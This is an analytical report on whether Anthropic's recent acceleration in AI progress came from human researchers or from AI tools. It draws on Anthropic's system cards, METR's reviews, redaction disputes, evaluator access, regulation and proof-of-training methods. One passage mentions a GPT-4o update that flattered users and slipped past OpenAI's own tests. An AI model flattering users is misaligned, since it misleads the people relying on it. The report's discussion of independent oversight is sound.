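Anthropic also had to explain why Mythos Preview had improved so much overall. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, for example by producing two years of progress in one. In April 2026 the company attributed the model's gains to human researchers and concluded that it had not reached the threshold. In November, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR published its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause by then. The two accounts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to.

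### The slope ratio

Anthropic's older tests had stopped being useful. In these tests, Anthropic gave a model research tasks and matched its score to the hours a person would need to achieve the same result. A model that failed was unlikely to speed up research much, but Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour mark on every task of this kind. In one task, it sped up language model training 52-fold on average, while a fourfold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic therefore added another measure to the model's system card, a slope ratio calculated on the AECI, its own version of the ECI.

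Anthropic built the AECI by using Epoch AI's fitting method and adding its own test results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests link the public results to the internal ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic uses each model's best setting and drops any model that does not beat all earlier ones. It then fits two straight lines to the remaining scores, one on each side of a chosen breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

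Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Such a wide range is normal when one model stands out. In an invented example, a company finishes a better model every two months, and each gains 2 points, or 12 points a year. Then one gains 7. Measured from the model just before it, the new pace is 42 points a year, 3.5 times the old one. Measured from three models back, the company gained 11 points in six months, or 22 a year, about 1.8 times the old pace. The start of a lasting acceleration would look much the same, and only the scores of later models would distinguish it from a one-time jump.

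Anthropic refitted the index 100 times on random samples of the benchmarks and tried removing whole groups of tests. It also checked whether earlier models would have looked like a break from the trend when they came out. Progress still appeared to speed up, but the size of the speed-up varied a lot. Most benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic was most unsure about which ones to include.

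Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. That is nearly right, but AI tools could also be keeping the pace steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. When the ratio is high, as it was for Mythos Preview, it can't show what caused the acceleration.

### Anthropic's case for human research

Anthropic gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled its pace. The most direct came from interviews with the people behind the advances. Anthropic reported that the older, weaker AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. It acknowledged that it was least able to substantiate this evidence in public, because the details were sensitive.

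It also argued that the measurement covers past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, but the threshold concerned how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors. The remaining reasons were that the 4× uplift staff reported would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that major discoveries initially credited to the model proved smaller on closer inspection.

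| Anthropic's reason | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Researchers made the advances without significant AI help | How capable the earlier public models were, but not how the researchers used them |
| Any AI help came from earlier models | The dates, since Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February |
| A 4× uplift is too small to double progress | The arithmetic, but not the survey answers or the elasticity |
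| Claims of major discoveries shrank on inspection | Very little, because Anthropic did not identify the discoveries |

Only the interviews directly address what caused the jump. The uplift survey and the supposed discoveries concern work done with Mythos Preview, after the jump had happened. The argument about timing would hold even if earlier AI models had caused the whole jump. These points better support the conclusion that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold than the claim that people made the gains.

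Public information gives that claim some indirect support. By Todd's account, the staff's median uplift was only 2× in February, when Mythos Preview entered internal use. To raise the pace of progress even 1.86-fold, an uplift of that size would require an elasticity of about 0.9, far above the estimates implied by Anthropic and Todd. AI tools therefore probably didn't cause most of the jump, unless staff badly underestimated how much the tools helped.

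Anthropic based its decision mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement rather than the slope ratio. The officer judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. The system card gives examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory answers, when it could have checked by sending a test message. In another, it wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding false statements, even after asking twice for a fact-check.

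Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

The failures are good evidence of the model's limits, but a tool can speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic accepted that narrower skills might double the pace of progress but considered this unlikely. It reasoned that because so much talent and compute already go into improving models, such skills would have to be extreme, and staff would notice them. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

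Outside reviewers received more detail about the human advances, and METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release. But the system card's account of the outside testing covers only the model's abilities and doesn't report what any reviewer concluded about who or what produced the gains.

A later public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend. That fits a one-off advance better than a lasting acceleration, but the evidence is weak. A model that scores below Mythos Preview sets no record, so it doesn't affect the slope ratio. A company can also release a weaker model to cut costs or reduce risk while it builds stronger ones internally. Even a real return to the old pace would not show whether people or AI had made the original advance.

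### METR's review of the February risk report

In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, automating research in any field was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence presented did not adequately support this conclusion.

Because the model had passed most of the automated tests, the risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk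 was very low.

METR also worried that the survey encouraged low answers. Employees were told in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees gave higher answers at first. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

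METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems. It considered the broad answer options and the reliance on employees' own impressions more serious. Its trial of AI coding tools had given it reason to distrust such impressions. It also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even if people still chose the direction.

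METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, so it isn't direct evidence against the April explanation. But it shows that Anthropic could reach a conclusion METR accepted and still not publish enough evidence to support it.

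In this pilot of the review process, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. METR recommended that Anthropic track more direct signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

### From the August risk report to November

Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company still did not believe that its models had reached the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public report and a private version, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR also thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold.

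Anthropic's published estimates soon approached a doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5× or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7× in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

METR conducted its larger investigation from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for internal models, measures of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees were credited with progress. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information entirely. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis,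 so METR had expert help but depended partly on people inside the company it was assessing.

METR had not expected a large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening, the team remained uncertain and partly divided after seeing the internal evidence. Most of those who worked on the project still concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

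### What METR measured

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7× in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included these models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and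 otherwise kept the same pace.

The later scores provide the evidence that was missing in April. An isolated jump followed by ordinary progress should have lowered the ratio. In the invented example, if three ordinary gains of 2 points followed the single gain of 7, the ratio measured from three models before the jump would fall from about 1.8 to 1.4. Anthropic's estimate instead rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, though the rise is small compared with the uncertainty.

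Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI estimate has a narrower interval, 1.5 to 2.8, because it covers only growth in the index. METR's range also allows for doubts about whether the index and the earlier period are a fair basis for comparison.

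METR thought the acceleration could be smaller than it looks, because the AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace would have been 20% faster, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

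OpenAI's record is a reason for caution about this explanation. Its researchers also use AI agents heavily, yet its models have improved only slightly faster than the field's recent trend. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, but if AI tools alone were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up more.

### What METR thinks caused the acceleration

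METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Additional compute for experiments could still have contributed by helping researchers test more ideas.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from the use of AI in research, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Part of the reasoning, as Rodriguez summarises it, is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

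That argument works well against a one-off breakthrough, which raises scores once and then stops adding to the pace. It works less well against hiring, because a company that keeps a larger research staff can keep progressing faster, at least until returns diminish. METR had headcount data and could check how much Anthropic's staff had grown, but readers of the public version have to take METR's conclusion about hiring largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

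Interviews with staff also suggested that AI had a large effect. METR considered them consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, while its fully autonomous contributions were still small. The Indian Express describes informal Slack polls in which employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence.

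With the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April figures, a 12× uplift would speed up progress by about 1.6×. This fits METR's estimate fairly well, but the elasticity and the 12× uplift are both uncertain.

METR's researchers also disagree about how much to infer from productivity data. One of them, Kwa (2026), concluded in July from Anthropic's code output that coding agents had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others disagreed with that conclusion.

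### Whether November contradicts April

METR's conclusion about October 2026 does not refute Anthropic's April explanation. Anthropic was explaining the advances that went into Mythos Preview, which was ready for internal use by late February. METR allowed that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when much of that work was probably under way. It also found that AI's contribution had grown over time. People could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI tools could have done more and more to sustain it.

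This account is plausible, but it depends on timing. A human breakthrough stops adding to the pace of progress once developers have fully exploited it, so AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the breakthrough's faded. Slower growth would have caused a temporary slowdown, and faster growth would have sped progress up again. There were only a handful of record-setting models in the past year, too few for the AECI to show whether either happened.

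METR's wording is also weaker than Anthropic's. Other causes could have played a large role in late 2025 even if AI contributed something to the advances behind Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic claimed that people made those advances without significant AI help. The indirect evidence from staff uplift makes Anthropic's claim reasonable, but outsiders still can't verify it.

In April, Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview's effect on later models had not yet appeared. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and METR found that progress remained fast through that period. METR's result can't separate Mythos Preview's contribution from that of other models, but it shows why a denial based on the previous model's development could soon become out of date.

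### What the public version leaves out

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to indicate which findings depended on that material.

Anthropic redacted the detailed list of data METR had seen, but allowed a summary. It also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR still reported that it had seen no strong evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more information, and readers cannot see which facts changed its view.

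Publishing the missing evidence might not have settled the dispute. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. But the redactions prevent other researchers from arguing for a different interpretation. METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR had some independence from Anthropic. According to KSL, it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so evidence of fast progress could attract investors. But evidence that AI had caused the progress could require Anthropic to adopt its promised security measures sooner.

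### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, so a doubling of overall progress is not enough to meet it. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's range, keeping AI's share at 80%.

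| Overall pace compared with before | Pace without AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× |

On METR's central estimates, AI has therefore not quite doubled the pace. Calculating the share on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result for the middle row (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7). But the range extends above and below a doubling, and Anthropic's policy gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

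Rodriguez explains that, by the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to monitor AI development inside the company and make its models harder to steal. A mistaken denial could delay these precautions when they are most needed.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published its findings. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he agreed with many of the conclusions. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was hard to say by how much. He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

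## What access and disclosure a real test needs

Anthropic's promised analysis will help outsiders judge its explanation only if it includes records that could prove the company wrong. The records needed depend on the dispute, and some would give away much less than others.

### Which record would settle which dispute

The table ranks the records by how much they would reveal to competitors, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, and it can change with how much detail each record includes.

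| Record | Dispute it would help settle | What rivals would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dated scores of unreleased models | Whether an acceleration lasted or was a single jump | How far ahead the company is |
| Compute used in each training stage | Whether a gain needed more pretraining or more RL | How the company splits its budget |
| Sources of training data | Whether a model learned from a rival's model | Which kinds of data to buy or copy |
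| List of training tasks | Whether a dangerous skill was a by-product | What to train on |
| Log of who or what produced each improvement | Whether people or AI caused a speed-up | What the improvements were |
| Ablation results | How much each ingredient contributed | Which methods work, and which to skip |

Anthropic has already published some scores for an unreleased model, Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that, according to the company's August risk report, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Rivals can learn from this that a higher score is possible, but not how to achieve it.

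Even very rough compute figures could be useful. Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ by a factor of 7 to 30, and OpenAI could settle most of that dispute by confirming that training took less than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

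A log of improvements would be most useful if staff wrote each entry when they adopted the change. Anthropic's April interviews and OpenAI's accounts of its Astra models relied on people remembering, sometimes months later, who had thought of what. A company could publish a coded version of the log without describing the ideas themselves. It would show the date and approximate size of each gain, and whether an AI system had proposed, implemented or tested the idea.

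Even a perfect log can't show whether people would have found the same idea a few weeks later without AI. To measure that, a company could randomly choose some projects to go without AI agents for a few months and compare their results with the rest. In METR's trial with outside developers, people withheld tasks they wanted to do with AI. An employer could avoid this problem by requiring every project to take part, though it would have to accept slower work on some of them.

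Ablations come last in the table because they would save a competitor the most work. Even failed experiments would help, because the competitor would know not to repeat them.

### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish makes the same argument in the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, and adds that a roadmap for going faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and calls this a trade-off Anthropic is still assessing.

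The case for keeping ablations and detailed logs secret is strong, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could double everyone's. But secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders who can't see the redacted text can't tell which passages would speed up rivals and which would only embarrass the company or lower its share price. METR could not always help them, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

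Critics of secrecy object that the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement, which METR itself considers less than ideal. They can also cite past cases. A draft report for California's government, described in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, discusses how the tobacco and energy industries tried to undermine evidence of the risks they posed, and argues that third-party assessments could have given decision-makers better evidence. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts can also catch honest mistakes, and suggests they might have noticed that a GPT-4o update flattered users, which OpenAI's own tests missed.

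One difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report is hard to justify as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

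The roadmap argument justifies withholding methods, but it gives little reason to withhold a company's uncertainty about a safety threshold. No competitor could build a better model by knowing that Anthropic's estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought the true figure might be higher. But that information matters a lot to a reader who wants to know whether the company has crossed a threshold that involves a doubling.

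### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

A confidential annex lets a reviewer compare what a company publishes with what it knows. In a 2025 pilot, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the redactions. This check is weaker when the reviewer isn't asked to judge the omissions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

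Several independent reviewers would help most where the evidence supports more than one interpretation, as METR found at Anthropic. If three teams recorded their estimates of AI's share before comparing them, and the estimates were 30%, 50% and 80%, readers would know not to rely heavily on any one figure. Close agreement would be more reassuring, unless the teams had all relied on the same Anthropic staff to explain the data.

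It would also help if one reviewer could see records from several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information about trends in their pace of progress. A reviewer with comparable records from Anthropic and OpenAI could investigate why heavy use of AI agents seems to have coincided with a doubling at one company and only a small change at the other. But the proposed protections against leaks include barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This would make such comparisons harder.

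Delayed publication would suit ablations and logs, because methods lose commercial value as rivals catch up. A Chinese model matched GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index after eight months, so details of two-year-old methods would probably help competitors little. Delayed publication would still discourage false claims, since companies would know that the records would eventually come out. But the records would come too late to help decide whether Anthropic should tighten its security now.

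Companies could also register predictions before they test a model. A developer would write down the score it expects and how much of the gain it expects from compute, data, people and AI tools, then deposit a sealed copy with a third party, so that almost nothing is revealed in advance. thezvi notes that Anthropic has already given METR forecasts of a future model's results. An accurate forecast of the score alone would be little evidence about the causes. The developer would also have to predict something that depends on them, such as how much smaller the gain would be if the final run used half the planned RL compute, and then test that prediction with a smaller run.

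### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". The Indian Express cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

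Ten days later, Anthropic announced the terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are clearly better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked that whole review, though it made no redactions.

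The arrangement could produce good evidence about causes, because embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and question employees while they still remember the decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of access as the goal. But model architecture is off limits. If a new network design made training twice as efficient, an evaluator who didn't know about it might credit the gain to better data or AI tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

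Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Funding is also a concern. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business will also embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

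### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer than the voluntary promises to requiring evidence about causes. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and the compute used for training, and must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, and to evaluate models itself.

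Officials could use these documents to test a claim that a model improved because of more compute or different data. They would learn less about AI's part in the research, because the documents do not have to include ablation results or a record of who had each idea. The duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover the unreleased models on which METR's estimate partly depends. The public sees only a summary of the training content, because officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

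California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly produces evidence about risks. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law could indirectly produce evidence about what causes AI systems to improve when a company's framework includes a threshold that depends on those causes, as Anthropic's does.

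Audits such as those Illinois requires may not show why a model improved, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without asking that question. To produce evidence about causes, the audit would have to cover the company's explanation for the improvement, and the auditor would need access to the records behind it.

Lawmakers could also demand the evidence in a particular case. thezvi endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Congress would then see what the company redacted, but it would have to decide, as the company did, what to publish.

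### Verifying a training run

All these arrangements assume that the records are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data and how much compute produced a model. The paper calls any such procedure a "proof of training data".

The developer first commits to a random seed, the number from which the computer generates the model's starting weights and other random choices. This prevents the developer from secretly starting with a model that has already learned something. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints and deposits a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and of the data used since the last one. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the files would produce a different one. Afterwards, a verifier picks some stretches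 of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data, and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones.

The verifier can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose the developer has divided the run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 100 of them. Repeating 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. For DeepSeek-V3, that would take about 81,000 chip-hours, or roughly $160,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. But if only 10 stretches were false, the verifier would have to repeat about 260, more than a quarter of the run, for the same chance. A small amount of undeclared training, such as a short round of distillation, would therefore be expensive to catch this way.

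Choi and colleagues add a check that takes less computation. A model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well, so the verifier can test a checkpoint on the data the developer says it has just used. If the checkpoint predicts that data no better than similar text, the developer probably didn't use it. Finding undeclared data is harder, because the verifier needs to guess which examples to try. In their experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on an earlier kind of training proof.

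The experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, so they do not establish that the method works at that scale. Repeating even 29 stretches in 1,000 of a run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take more than four times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Rounding also varies slightly with the order in which chips do the calculations, so an honest repeat may not match the original exactly. The verifier therefore has to allow some margin, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within it. For RL, the verifier would also have to reproduce or check the model's attempts and their scores.

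The verifier also needs the data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the verifier would probably have to work on the developer's premises or in a secure facility that both sides trust. Neither DeepSeek's account of V3 nor Anthropic's public account of Mythos Preview came with a proof of this kind. Such a proof could settle whether DeepSeek's run took 2.788 million chip-hours. It could also show which tasks Mythos Preview had trained on, but not whether a person or an AI system had thought of the methods.
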